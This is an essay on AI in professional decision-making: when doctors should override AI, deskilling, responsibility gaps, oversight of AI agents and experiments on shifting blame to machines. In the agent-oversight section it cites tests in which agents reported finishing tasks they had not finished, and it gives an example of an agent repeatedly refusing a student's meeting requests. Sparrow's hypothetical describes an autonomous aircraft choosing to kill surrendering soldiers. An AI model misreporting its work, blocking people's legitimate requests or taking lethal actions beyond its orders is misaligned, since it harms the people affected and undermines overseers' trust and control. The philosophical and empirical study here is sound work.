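| Favourable ratings for history-taking in 159 simulated consultations (Google's AMIE) | 85% | 50% |
| Appropriate treatment in simulated consultations (AMIE) | 90% | 37% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first in complex real cases (OpenAI's o3) | 60% of 377 cases | 15.9% of a 302-case subset |
| Median reasoning score on six written cases (OpenAI's GPT-4) | 92% | 74%, or 76% with GPT-4's help |
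| Median days to reach the best insulin dose (voice-based AI, randomised trial) | 15 | More than 56 |

The GPT-4 trial bears most directly on deference. Researchers randomly assigned 50 doctors to work through the cases using their usual resources, with or without GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 did not measurably change their scores, although the model scored much higher by itself. The researchers suggested that doctors may have written poor prompts, stuck with their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions, but as Sánchez points out, the trial did not test these explanations.

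The same pattern appears outside medicine. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in these experiments the combination beat the human by 0.46 standard deviations when the human was the better performer, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better.

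Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI and found a similar result. Humans working with AI outperformed humans alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the human alone and the AI alone. The 0.35 figure is much less certain, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons tested the AI alone. Combinations tended to do better when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task, though Vaccaro and colleagues regard that finding as exploratory.

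Critics of the *JAMA* article have mostly disputed whether AI's test results carry over to patient care. In *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026), the cardiologist Eric Topol objects that the cited studies did not take place in real-world medicine, so the superiority of AI "remains unproven". *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* describes a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics in which AI support improved doctors' records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. The trial tested AI as an aid, so it doesn't refute a claim about AI working alone, but it does show that doctors can score better on the steps of care without their patients becoming healthier.

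Some of the comparisons were also unequal. In 56 difficult cases, Microsoft's diagnostic system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as doctors, but the doctors could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Two of the article's four authors also have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

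Emanuel's case is probably stronger than it looks, because the evidence is old. Developers have since replaced GPT-4 and o3, and many studies tested models that hadn't been set up for clinical work, according to epocrates. Autonomous AI has also passed at least one test on real patients. Sánchez reports that in a trial with 900 diabetics, a system that screened for eye disease without a specialist caught 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of patients without the disease.

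In breast screening, on the other hand, doctors and AI work well together. A Swedish trial randomised nearly 106,000 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading supported by AI. The AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, with 44% less reading work. Since no group had its scans read by AI alone, we cannot tell from the trial how much the radiologists contributed. But Emanuel and his co-authors themselves treat radiology as an exception, because AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists.

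Such studies have a more basic limit. To score a doctor against a machine, researchers need a right answer, or at least a marking scheme that experts accept. Their evidence is therefore best where the facts settle the matter, and least useful for deciding what the man of 88 should do about his operation.

The AMA relies on that distinction. At its 2026 annual meeting, it adopted a policy that AI should assist and not decide autonomously. *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), a framework it released that August, concedes that technology will change doctors' tasks, but holds that they remain responsible for balancing competing risks and for decisions that fit a patient's circumstances, preferences and goals. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, put it more bluntly when he asked Owens whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat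 them in an emergency room.

Whyte's question is weaker than the framework. A patient with chest pain mostly wants to survive, and he might well choose the model if it were better at keeping him alive. The framework gives doctors a good reason to stay involved in deciding what to do, but no reason to overrule a more accurate diagnosis from the model.

### When overriding helps

Whether a doctor should overrule an AI system depends on how many of its mistakes she catches and how many of its right answers she changes to wrong ones.

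Suppose an AI system gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong. A doctor reviews all of them and corrects 30 of the 50 errors, but she also wrongly overrides 5% of the 950 right answers, or about 47. With the 20 errors she missed and the 47 she introduced, the total rises from 50 to about 67.

She breaks even when the right answers she overturns equal the errors she corrects. Here that means 30 out of 950, or about 3.2%. In general, if *e* is the system's error rate and *c* is the share of its errors that she corrects, overriding reduces errors only if the share of right answers she overturns is below:

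*c* × *e* / (1 − *e*)

This limit shrinks quickly as the system improves. Emanuel told Southwick that when AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors' corrections are more likely to introduce a mistake than to remove one. If the doctor still catches 60% of the errors, she adds more mistakes than she removes once she overturns more than about 6 right answers in every 10,000.

She would find it hard to notice that she was doing harm. In the first example, she makes about 77 overrides, and 30 of them are correct. She is likely to remember the patients she saved, and unless someone keeps records, she may never learn about the others. Doctors also seem prone to this mistake. According to Medical Economics, about 75% of studies have found algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice even after hearing that it is more accurate, and the effect is strongest among highly trained experts.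 Doctors can also make the opposite mistake, called automation bias, by accepting a machine's output without adequate checking.

But counting errors treats them all as equally bad. If the errors the doctor corrects would have killed people, and the ones she introduces lead only to an unnecessary scan, she may be doing a lot of good. With these figures, her overrides do more good than harm if the errors she corrects would have done, on average, more than about 1.6 times as much harm as the ones she introduces.

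She could also override more selectively. Suppose she reconsiders only 100 of the 1,000 cases, in which she has information the system was not given, such as that the patient stopped taking his pills. The system is wrong in 25 of these cases. She corrects 20 of them and spoils 5% of the other 75 answers, or about 4. Total errors fall from 50 to about 34. She is no better at diagnosis, but she has used judgment about when her own opinion is more likely to be right than the machine's. Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The Promise and Perils of AI in Medicine*, asked philosophers to consider how much weight a machine's advice deserves in medical decisions. The example suggests that the answer can vary from case to case, even for one doctor using one system.

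The argument for deference is sound when the AI is more accurate and the doctor has no information that it lacks, and deferring is then itself a good professional judgment. Requiring her always to defer or to form her own view of everything would give up something of value.

### Losing the skill

A doctor needs to know her subject to judge when a machine is wrong, but relying on the machine may erode that knowledge. Losing one's own ability by relying on a machine is called deskilling.

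The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopy at four Polish centres. The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 procedures each. In late 2021 their centres began to use AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones. The researchers suggested that continuous use of AI can leave doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it (Lenharo, 2026, *Is AI ruining our skills?*).

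The study is weak evidence of lasting harm, although a fall of a fifth within three months is alarming. After the AI arrived, the centres randomly chose which colonoscopies would use it, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, but that doesn't make the earlier and later periods comparable. Sánchez points out that a change in the mix of patients, the season or another trend could explain part of the drop. The size of the fall is also uncertain, plausibly anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

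A Norwegian trial has since found no such effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Experienced doctors' rates changed little across the three periods (28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%). Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while using AI. Their rate after they stopped was 36.3%, which was not significantly different from their original rate once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline.

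The two main studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may be a lapse of attention that wears off once doctors stop using AI altogether. If so, doctors' underlying skill may be intact, but they could still do worse when their hospital loses its computers for a day, because they would be in the same situation as the Polish doctors. The Norwegian trial also has weaknesses, since several of the inexperienced doctors did very few procedures in the last phase, and the AI had not helped the experienced ones, who may therefore never have come to rely on it.

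Trainees, by contrast, may never acquire the skill. Lenharo describes a trial in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a coding task and prompted half of them to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%, and the assisted engineers did especially badly on finding errors in code. The trial was small and covered only one task, but a supervisor of AI has to be able to find errors. In *AI made me a better doctor* (The Straits Times, 2026), the physician Rachael Bedard has a similar worry about medicine, because her students, unlike her, cannot be confident that they mastered the work before AI arrived.

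Some skills are not worth keeping once a better machine makes them unnecessary. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and hospital executive, used to worry about young colleagues who trained on keyhole and robotic surgery and did not know how to open an abdomen if something went wrong (Tanner, 2026, *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*). Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, many of those complications no longer require opening the abdomen. But as long as doctors are expected to supervise the machine, they will need to be able to tell whether it is right.

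The philosopher Shannon Vallor has extended the idea to ethics. In a 2015 paper she argued that people acquire moral skills, like other practical skills, through practice, as Aristotle thought, and can fail to develop them if technology removes the chances to practise. She called this moral deskilling. One of her examples was autonomous weapons. A soldier learns restraint partly by having to decide whether to fire. A doctor presumably learns how to help a family decide about a dying parent by doing it badly at first, with a senior colleague in the room. If a system recommends the decision and drafts the conversation, the doctor may get through it without learning much.

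The colonoscopy studies are no evidence either way, because they did not measure moral skills, and it is not obvious how one would. The argument is plausible mainly because so many other skills fade without practice. Vallor allowed that technology could also improve moral skills, and AI that took over routine diagnosis might give doctors more time for hard conversations. Sparrow and Hatherley doubt that it will. Hospitals can count patients more easily than they can measure care, so they are likely to use any time that AI saves to see more patients.

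### Judging the system

If AI makes more of the decisions in individual cases, practitioners might apply their judgment to the AI instead. They could choose which systems to use, test them, decide which patients, buildings or targets each one is suitable for, and withdraw any that fail. The AMA's framework already lists stewardship of technology among a physician's enduring responsibilities.

Medicine has badly needed this kind of judgment. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Sánchez observes that clinicians who see alerts one patient at a time cannot see such a pattern. They could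 not have corrected the problem, however good their judgment about individual patients.

Testing a system also involves choices that can't be settled by data alone, such as how many false alarms are worth one early warning of sepsis. Another American program selected patients for extra care by using their past medical costs as a measure of how ill they were. Because less had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the program passed over many Black patients who needed help. It predicted costs accurately, but it was wrong to treat cost as illness, and a doctor who thought about what the extra care was for might have caught the error.

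These decisions fit the definition of judgment. Aristotle counted lawmaking as a form of practical wisdom, and a doctor who decides that a dosing system may act alone for healthy adults but not for children is doing something similar. Engineers and officers have long worked this way too. A committee that writes a building code is judging thousands of floors in advance, and a commander who forbids the use of a weapon in towns is judging strikes before anyone proposes them.

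Whether a judgment is still the profession's depends on who makes it. If a software company sets an AI product's thresholds and a hospital's finance department chooses the product, those decisions require judgment, but no doctor has exercised any. According to Owens, the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, has raised the possibility of assessing generative AI devices much as physicians are evaluated. Doctors could then have a large part in setting the standard, as they have in licensing each other, or regulators and manufacturers could set it. Engineering law is stricter about individual designs, since an engineer must have responsible charge of a design, with direct control and personal supervision, before she seals it.

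The profession also has to keep enough skill to do the testing, because somebody has to know the right diagnosis to judge whether a system diagnoses well. Later generations of doctors may be less able to tell. Sánchez proposes that hospitals monitor how often clinicians override AI and audit how well they perform without it. For instance, doctors could diagnose a random sample of patients before seeing the system's answer. They would get regular practice, and the hospital would learn whether the doctors or the system did better and whether overriding helped.

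Even a well-tested system leaves some judgment to the doctor. The committee that approved it decided for types of patient and will never meet the 88-year-old man. His doctor has to notice if he is unlike the patients on whom the committee tested the system, and ask what he wants from the time he has left. She can do both while deferring to the system's diagnosis. But if her hospital gives her no say over the system, no record of its errors and no time to talk to him, she is exercising very little professional judgment, whatever her colleagues on the committee have done.

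## The responsibility gap

A doctor who defers to a diagnostic system because it is more accurate than she is will occasionally pass on a wrong diagnosis. If a patient dies because of an error that she could not detect and the developers could not have predicted, it is hard to say who is to blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. A machine causes harm and it seems that someone should be responsible, but nobody meets the conditions for being responsible.

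In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias gave the problem its name. Robert Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007), made a similar argument about weapons. Together, their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. People are to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what happened and could have foreseen it.
2. Learning machines cause some harms that no human being could control or foresee.
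3. The machine is not a moral agent, so it cannot be to blame either.
4. So nobody is to blame for these harms.
5. But harms of this kind call for someone to be responsible.
6. So there is a gap between the responsibility we need and the responsibility that anyone has.

### How learning machines upset the usual rule

Matthias begins with the ordinary rule that the user is responsible for what happens if a machine works as its maker said it would, and the maker is responsible if it doesn't. The maker hands control to the user through the manual, which describes what the machine will do. If someone burns his house down with a candle, we blame him, but if the candle explodes, we blame the manufacturer. Society sometimes accepts a loss without blaming anyone, as when a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover into a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive.

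Now suppose the rover learns. It photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was and steers by that record. If it drives into a hole, the technician did not send it there. The programmer can reply that his method was sound, and that the rover acted on a record it made on Mars and he never saw.

Matthias thinks that programmers have gradually lost control of their programs. They can inspect every line of an ordinary program, but a neural network stores what it has learned as numbers that nobody can interpret directly, so its developers can only test it and observe what it does. Some systems also keep learning while in use, and they have to make mistakes to learn. For example, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower must keep trying different ways of handling it, and may one day strand an executive on the 34th floor. A hospital can avoid this problem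 by buying a diagnostic system that stops learning before its release, but the doctors still cannot inspect it to see how it will assess an unusual patient.

Matthias's medical example is a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images in places with no experienced pathologist. Its developers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant more false alarms. When it diagnoses cancer in a healthy man, the developers can say that they chose the less dangerous kind of error and made the program's limits clear. Requiring a pathologist to check the result would defeat the program's purpose.

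This example also exposes a weak point in Matthias's argument, because the developers knew there would be false alarms even though they could not foresee this man's. Matthias denies that such statistical knowledge settles who is responsible, because a statistic is no guarantee against error. Much of the later dispute is about whether he set the standard of foresight too high.

### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

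Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The machine does this for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources or that killing them would frighten the others, rather than through a targeting error or confusion about its orders. If a human pilot had done this, prosecutors would charge him with a war crime.

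The programmers are the obvious people to blame, and Sparrow would blame them if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong people, in which case the army accepted the risk. A machine that learns from experience can also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them would then be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

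The commander who sent the aircraft seems a better candidate for responsibility, but the more freely the aircraft chooses its targets, the less fair it is to punish him for its choices. An officer who orders an artillery barrage answers for the shells that land off target, because he accepted that risk when he gave the order. Sparrow allows that the same reasoning applies to the autonomous weapons that existed when he wrote. It applies less well to a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because the commander's orders influence what it does but do not determine it.

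The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. We could confine, damage or fine it, but Sparrow thinks that none of this would be punishment unless the machine suffered in a way we would regret if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person, so an army that built such machines to spare its soldiers would have to grieve for the machines as it does for soldiers.

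Sparrow considers this a reason not to use such weapons at all. He allows for occasional accidents, but holds that a war can be just only if someone can generally be held responsible for the deaths in it. Otherwise, he argues, we treat our enemies like vermin, and their families never learn who killed them and why. An army with these weapons must either hold nobody responsible for the soldiers they kill or punish an officer for something he did not control.

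The case depends on a machine that is independent enough to break the commander's connection with the killings, but not so independent that it is guilty of them. Sparrow compares it to child soldiers, who make real decisions in battle but do not understand them well enough to deserve punishment. The comparison may undermine his view that nobody is to blame. When a commander sends armed children into a village and they kill people, most of us blame him all the more, because he gave weapons to people he could not trust to restrain themselves. Sparrow could reply that we blame the commander for using children, which is different from blaming him for each killing as if he had ordered it. That difference is real, and it suggests that some blame remains in the case of the aircraft, though less than a massacre deserves.

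### Many hands

People often confuse the responsibility gap with an older problem that political theorists call the problem of many hands. Suppose a hospital's dosing software recommends a tenfold overdose. The developer had trained it on records with inconsistent units, the hospital's technicians had skipped a test, a pharmacist had silenced the alerts and the doctor was in a hurry. Responsibility is hard to trace because it is spread across several people, but an investigator with enough time could find those who fell short. In a true responsibility gap, the investigator would find that everyone had done their job properly. The two problems can overlap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that bureaucracies and companies could produce harms for which no individual was to blame long before machine learning.

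Some apparent gaps exist only because investigators overlook people. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) discusses AI that advises governments on whether to go to war. When such a system fails, people tend to blame a design fault or a user's error and forget the integrators, who fit the system into an existing organisation and make sure that its users can interpret it. The paper compares this with the Japanese navy's use of codes in 1942. To confirm that "AF" stood for Midway, American codebreakers arranged a false message that the island was short of water. The Japanese then reported that AF was short of water. Better training could have taught the Japanese to vary their codewords, but an inquiry into only the code's designers and the radio operators might have missed this.

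Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, describe a responsibility gap that can arise without a machine. Factories A and B each have 20 kilograms of a pollutant, and 15 kilograms is enough to kill the fish in a river. A decides whether to dump its waste, and then B decides, knowing what A did. On a strict definition, a factory is responsible for the dead fish only if it had an option that would have saved them whatever the other factory did. If A dumps its waste, the fish die whatever B does, so B is not responsible. A is not responsible either, because B could have killed the fish even if A had not dumped.

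But if A had held back, the fish's survival would have depended on B alone, and B would have been responsible for killing them. A is therefore responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible for their deaths. Jiang and Naumov prove that when each member of a group acts once, in order, and the group breaks its rule, someone is always responsible, either for the breach or for a gap in responsibility like this one.

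Most people would blame factory A, which suggests that the definition is too strict. But the idea of being responsible for a gap is useful. A hospital might install a dosing system that keeps no records and assign nobody to check it. No one would then be to blame for a particular overdose, but the hospital would still be to blame for the arrangement.

### Which kind of responsibility is missing

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher separates compensating victims from punishing wrongdoers. Legislatures can secure compensation, for instance through an insurance fund, but punishment is harder. Danaher cites evidence that people in all societies punish those who break the rules, sometimes even when doing so leaves them worse off, and that they try to match the punishment to the blame. As robots do more, they will cause more harm, and people will look for someone to blame.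 But a robot lacks the mental capacities needed to deserve punishment, and its makers may have neither intended the harm nor been reckless about it. Each member of the large teams that build robots may also bear only a small share of any blame. Danaher uses the term "retribution gap" for the resulting situation, in which people want to punish someone but nobody deserves punishment.

A strict believer in retribution could answer that there is no gap, since no guilty person goes free. Danaher accepts this, but worries about what people will do when they can't satisfy their wish to punish. One danger is that they will find a scapegoat, and a professional is a convenient one. A grieving family knows who their doctor is, but they cannot punish a neural network and may never learn who developed it.

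Danaher thinks that only gross negligence or worse deserves retributive punishment, so his argument does not rule out milder blame. A doctor who was a little careless in trusting a system may deserve a reprimand but not prison.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that Matthias and Sparrow found only one of four gaps:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for a wrong | An avoidable crash in an automated car that no individual could predict or prevent |
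| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons and actions to each other | A doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for her diagnosis |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to the public | A welfare agency whose contractor will not say why its software made mistakes |
| Active responsibility | People who see their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | Soldiers who use a new weapon illegally because of poor training or pressure from superiors |

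Moral accountability is close to answerability. Active responsibility is role responsibility together with the awareness, skill and motivation to fulfil it. Machine learning is only one cause of gaps in these forms of responsibility. They can also arise when companies keep their software secret or when engineers sincerely believe that a product's social effects are someone else's responsibility.

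The gap in active responsibility matters most to a profession. Professions have always accepted some harms for which nobody is to blame, since patients die even in operations that surgeons perform perfectly. A doctor can give a patient a decent account of a diagnosis without knowing how an AI system reached it, if she can say how well the system performs, why it suited this patient and what she checked. But she can say these things only if she or her colleagues thought it was their job to find out. The hospitals that trusted the Epic Sepsis Model without checking it did not find out, and no later inquiry could make up for that lack of care. Professions train and license their members largely so that they will recognise such duties as their own.

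Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, argues that there is no gap in blame. The more urgent problem, in Khomkhunsorn's view, is that people who rely too much on automation may stop seeing its results as their own, and then fail to notice that others could rightly blame them.

### Arguments that there is no gap in blame

Several philosophers have argued that the ordinary rules for assigning responsibility are good enough. Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer argued in 2017 that AI has not fundamentally changed how we assign moral and legal responsibility. Johannes Himmelreich has argued that commanders have control over whether autonomous weapons cause harm. Khomkhunsorn builds on their work. Matthias seems to require full and direct control over a machine's actions, but partial or indirect control may be enough for blame, and whoever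 decides to deploy a dangerous machine has that much control. People who put a machine on the road or the battlefield can also foresee that it may kill someone, even if they cannot say how.

When a machine causes harm, either someone was careless in building, testing or deploying it and is to blame, or nobody was. If nobody was careless, the harm is like the death of a pedestrian who darts in front of a careful driver. It is terrible, but nobody deserves blame for it, so there is no responsibility gap.

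Simpson and Müller, who defend some autonomous weapons, make a similar point about bridges. We accept that a bridge may collapse even though its engineers took every reasonable precaution. They would accept the same of robots if the makers kept the risk of failure as low as the technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this comes close to assuming what is in dispute. We can call a bridge engineer careful or careless because her profession has settled what careful work is. There is much less agreement about how thoroughly a hospital should test a diagnostic system, and until there is a standard, any hospital can claim that its testing was thorough enough. The reply is fair, but professions know how to close this gap, since they have long written standards of care.

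Sparrow's case shows a limit of the appeal to negligence. A commander who deploys a badly tested aircraft is guilty of carelessness. That is a serious fault, but it is different from deciding to kill prisoners, and it would be unjust to punish him as if he had made that decision.

Daniel Tigard denied the gap on different grounds in a 2021 paper, arguing that responsibility is a flexible set of practices that can extend to machines. People can correct, restrict or withdraw a machine, for instance, much as they respond to a small child's misbehaviour without treating the child as a criminal. These responses are sensible, but a regulator who withdraws a dangerous drug is not holding the drug responsible, and that difference would probably matter to a bereaved family.

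### Too many responsible people

Maximilian Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that AI creates an abundance of responsible people. He uses "responsibility" to mean answerability. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm she caused or contributed to if she had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if she did nothing wrong.

Kiener takes his main example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own, but it would be callous of him to shrug and say that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks that the parents can demand an answer and that the driver owes them one, even if he can only say that he did his best and that it was beyond his control. Kiener explains this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If you should have taken your children to the beach today and didn't, your reason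 to take them remains, so you should do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least apologising. Similarly, the driver cannot undo the death, so he owes the family the next best thing, which is an answer.

When a self-driving car crashes, many people are in the driver's position. In one of Kiener's cases, Carol wrote software that speeds the car up when the road looks clear, but it occasionally mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. The car speeds up in fog and skids, which would not have happened without both the software and the tyres. Carol and Dan each helped to cause the crash and each had a duty to guard against crashes, so each is answerable for the whole of it, and Carol's responsibility does not reduce Dan's.

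Kiener admits that having many responsible people also creates a problem. Nobody can question every engineer, tester, regulator and manager behind a crash, but it seems arbitrary to pick out a few. If 300 people each owe a victim an explanation, the victim may feel much as if nobody does. Professions can help by deciding in advance who must answer first. A patient's family should be able to ask the doctor rather than have to find the engineer who trained the model. The doctor is better placed than the family to demand answers from the hospital and the manufacturer.

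None of this gives us someone to blame. Kiener doubts we would need to blame anyone if people reliably answered for the harms they helped cause, unless their answers revealed a fault. If Danaher is right about human psychology, many victims will still want someone to blame, but that does not make anyone guilty.

### Answering for AI agents

AI agents pursue a goal through many steps without asking permission for each, which makes it harder to say what an answerable person should have done. Nobody can approve every step without losing most of an agent's benefit. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) propose in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that the overseer should do much of her work before and after the agent acts. Beforehand, she specifies the agent's purpose, what it may do, which considerations it should weigh and when it must stop and ask her. Afterwards, she reads its records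 and revises her instructions.

In their example, the head of a research group has an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour. It keeps declining a student's requests for meetings, and the student gradually loses supervision, though no single refusal looks important. Baum and colleagues hold that the head must answer to the student because looking after students is part of her role and she had a chance to take precautions when she set up the agent. This holds even if she cannot reconstruct how the agent weighed the messages. If her instructions were sensible and she checked the records conscientiously, she owes the student an explanation but deserves no blame. If she wrote careless instructions or never looked at the records, she may well be to blame. If the agent failed to follow sound instructions, its provider has to answer for that failure.

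This suits professional life because it begins with duties that people already have. It also means that people should not yet deploy a high-risk agent that nobody can genuinely oversee, which may rule out many uses. Overseers need accurate records, but Baum and colleagues cite tests in which agents reported completing tasks that they had not completed. They leave aside cases in which several people share oversight of an agent, although hospitals and armies often work that way.

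### Gaps that might be welcome

Danaher has since argued that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. In a 2022 paper, he considers tragic choices, in which a person does some wrong whatever she decides. An example might be a doctor who has one ventilator and two patients who will die without it. She may feel guilty for years even though she chose as well as anyone could. If a machine made the choice and nobody was responsible for it, she would escape this burden.

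The relief could be real, and the patients might lose little if none had a stronger claim than the others. But people have to decide what the machine should consider, so some of the tragic choice passes to whoever decides that age, say, should count. Deciding this in a committee is probably less painful than deciding at a bedside, which may be an improvement, but the committee still has to justify its decision to the family of the patient who died. People may also be tempted to call a choice tragic when it is only unpleasant. A commander under pressure to bomb a house with children inside may wish that a machine would decide for him, when he ought to refuse.

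### When the deployer holds a licence

When a licensed professional deploys the machine, the weakest premise of the responsibility gap argument is that no one could control or foresee the harm. Whether that is true depends on what people must foresee to be blamed. If they had to foresee the particular failure, the premise would often be true, but professions do not accept that standard. An anaesthetist cannot know which patient will react badly to a drug, but she knows that some will, and we blame her if she has no treatment ready. If people need only foresee the kind of harm, a doctor who deploys a diagnostic system nearly always can, and so can an officer with a targeting tool or an engineer with a design program. Knowing how such work goes wrong is part of the expertise that qualifies them for their positions.

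Professionals also have more control than ordinary users. Someone who buys a self-driving car largely has to trust the manufacturer's claims about it. A doctor who runs her own practice can test a system, limit its use or drop it. If she does none of this and a child dies because the system was never suitable for children, she cannot use the network's opacity as an excuse, because she knew about it when she chose the system.

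A smaller gap remains when a doctor tests a system properly, uses it as intended and still loses a patient to an error that nobody could have caught. She is answerable but not to blame, like a surgeon whose patient dies after a well-performed operation.

The premise is much stronger when professionals did not choose the system. A junior doctor whose hospital requires her to use it, or an officer who has a minute to act on its output, may have little control over what it does. The people who chose the system had more control, but many of them are managers, procurement officials or software executives, whom no profession can discipline by revoking a licence.

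## Moral buck-passing: experiments on shifting responsibility to machines

Moral buck-passing is handing a decision to another person or a machine, or blaming them afterwards, in order to carry less of the responsibility. A doctor, for example, may buy an untested diagnostic system partly to avoid hard decisions, and may not feel to blame for relying on it. Psychologists and economists can test buck-passing because it concerns how people behave and feel, whereas the responsibility gap concerns who is actually responsible. Either can occur without the other. The doctor passes the buck although she is plainly to blame, while an engineer may torment himself over a collapse that nobody could have prevented.

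People can shift responsibility to a machine in three ways. They can delegate a decision to it, feel less responsible for a decision they make or supervise because it is involved, or blame it after something goes wrong. A person may do one of these without the others. For example, a commander might hand a decision to a machine and still take all the blame for the result.

Buck-passing is one kind of moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people switch off their own moral standards to do wrong without feeling bad. The data scientist Rumman Chowdhury coined "moral outsourcing" for the related habit of blaming technology, rather than the people who make or use it, for harm.

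A doctor who defers to a system only because it diagnoses better than she does is not passing the buck. Whether delegation counts as buck-passing depends on the motive, and a rough test is whether she would still hand over the decision if she had to bear full responsibility for the result. In the better experiments, researchers try to apply something like this test.

### Delegation between people

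People shifted responsibility to each other long before they could shift it to machines. In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), participants repeatedly either decided how much money to share with someone else or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, often close to nothing. Neither the participants nor their agents had to feel greedy, because the participants had only hired someone and the agents were only doing their job.

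Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, measured blame by how much money players took from one another as punishment. Students in Zurich played in groups of four. Player A could choose a fair split, with 5 points for everyone, or an unfair one, with 9 each for A and player B and 1 each for the other two. A could also leave the choice to B, who had just as much to gain from being unfair. One of the two players who stood to lose could then spend a point to take up to seven points from the other players.

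When A chose the unfair split himself, the losers took an average of 4.27 points from him. When he delegated and B chose it, they took only 1.31 from A and 3.96 from B. Delegating was A's most profitable move, and players seem to have realised this, since 17% delegated when nobody could punish them and 56% did when someone could. In a ten-round version, the losers did not start punishing delegators more as the game went on, and delegation rose from 53% in the first half to 66% in the second.

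Bartling and Fischbacher explain the pattern with a simple measure of responsibility:

player's responsibility = increase in the chance of the unfair split due to that player / total increase due to all players

In the main experiment, 17% of A players chose the unfair split and 56% delegated to B players, who chose it 40% of the time. Before anyone acted, the chance of an unfair split was therefore 0.17 + 0.56 × 0.40, or about 39%. A's delegation raised it to 40%, and B's choice of the unfair split raised it to 100%. A therefore bears only about 2% of the responsibility.

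This measure predicted punishment better than theories based only on how unequal the result is or what the players intended. But it understates the blame A deserves, because he could have guaranteed a fair split and chose not to. It also compares his choice with what players usually do. If every doctor in a hospital delegated carelessly, none of them would raise the chance of harm above the usual level, and by this measure they would all be innocent.

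In another version, A could delegate only to a computerised die, which chose the unfair split 40% of the time. The losers took 2.98 points from A when the die chose the unfair split, compared with 4.64 when he chose it himself, even though nobody can sensibly blame a die. Delegating to the die cut A's punishment by about a third, compared with more than two-thirds for delegating to a person. This left open whether people would treat AI more like the person or the die.

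### Handing moral choices to AI

Surveys have generally found that people dislike the idea of machines making moral decisions. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, found that people behave differently when the decision is their own. Two experiments offered 5,639 participants a choice between two donations. The default was $5 for a mosquito net to protect one child, and the alternative was $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. Depending on their group, participants could instead leave the choice to an AI or to another participant, and would then never learn the outcome.

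In the first experiment, with 800 participants, mostly students in Karlsruhe, 17% delegated to the AI and 6.75% to the person. The second used broader samples of Germans and Americans, of whom 27.8% delegated to the AI and 18.3% to the person. The delegation rate was about ten percentage points higher for the AI in both experiments, though most people in every group decided for themselves.

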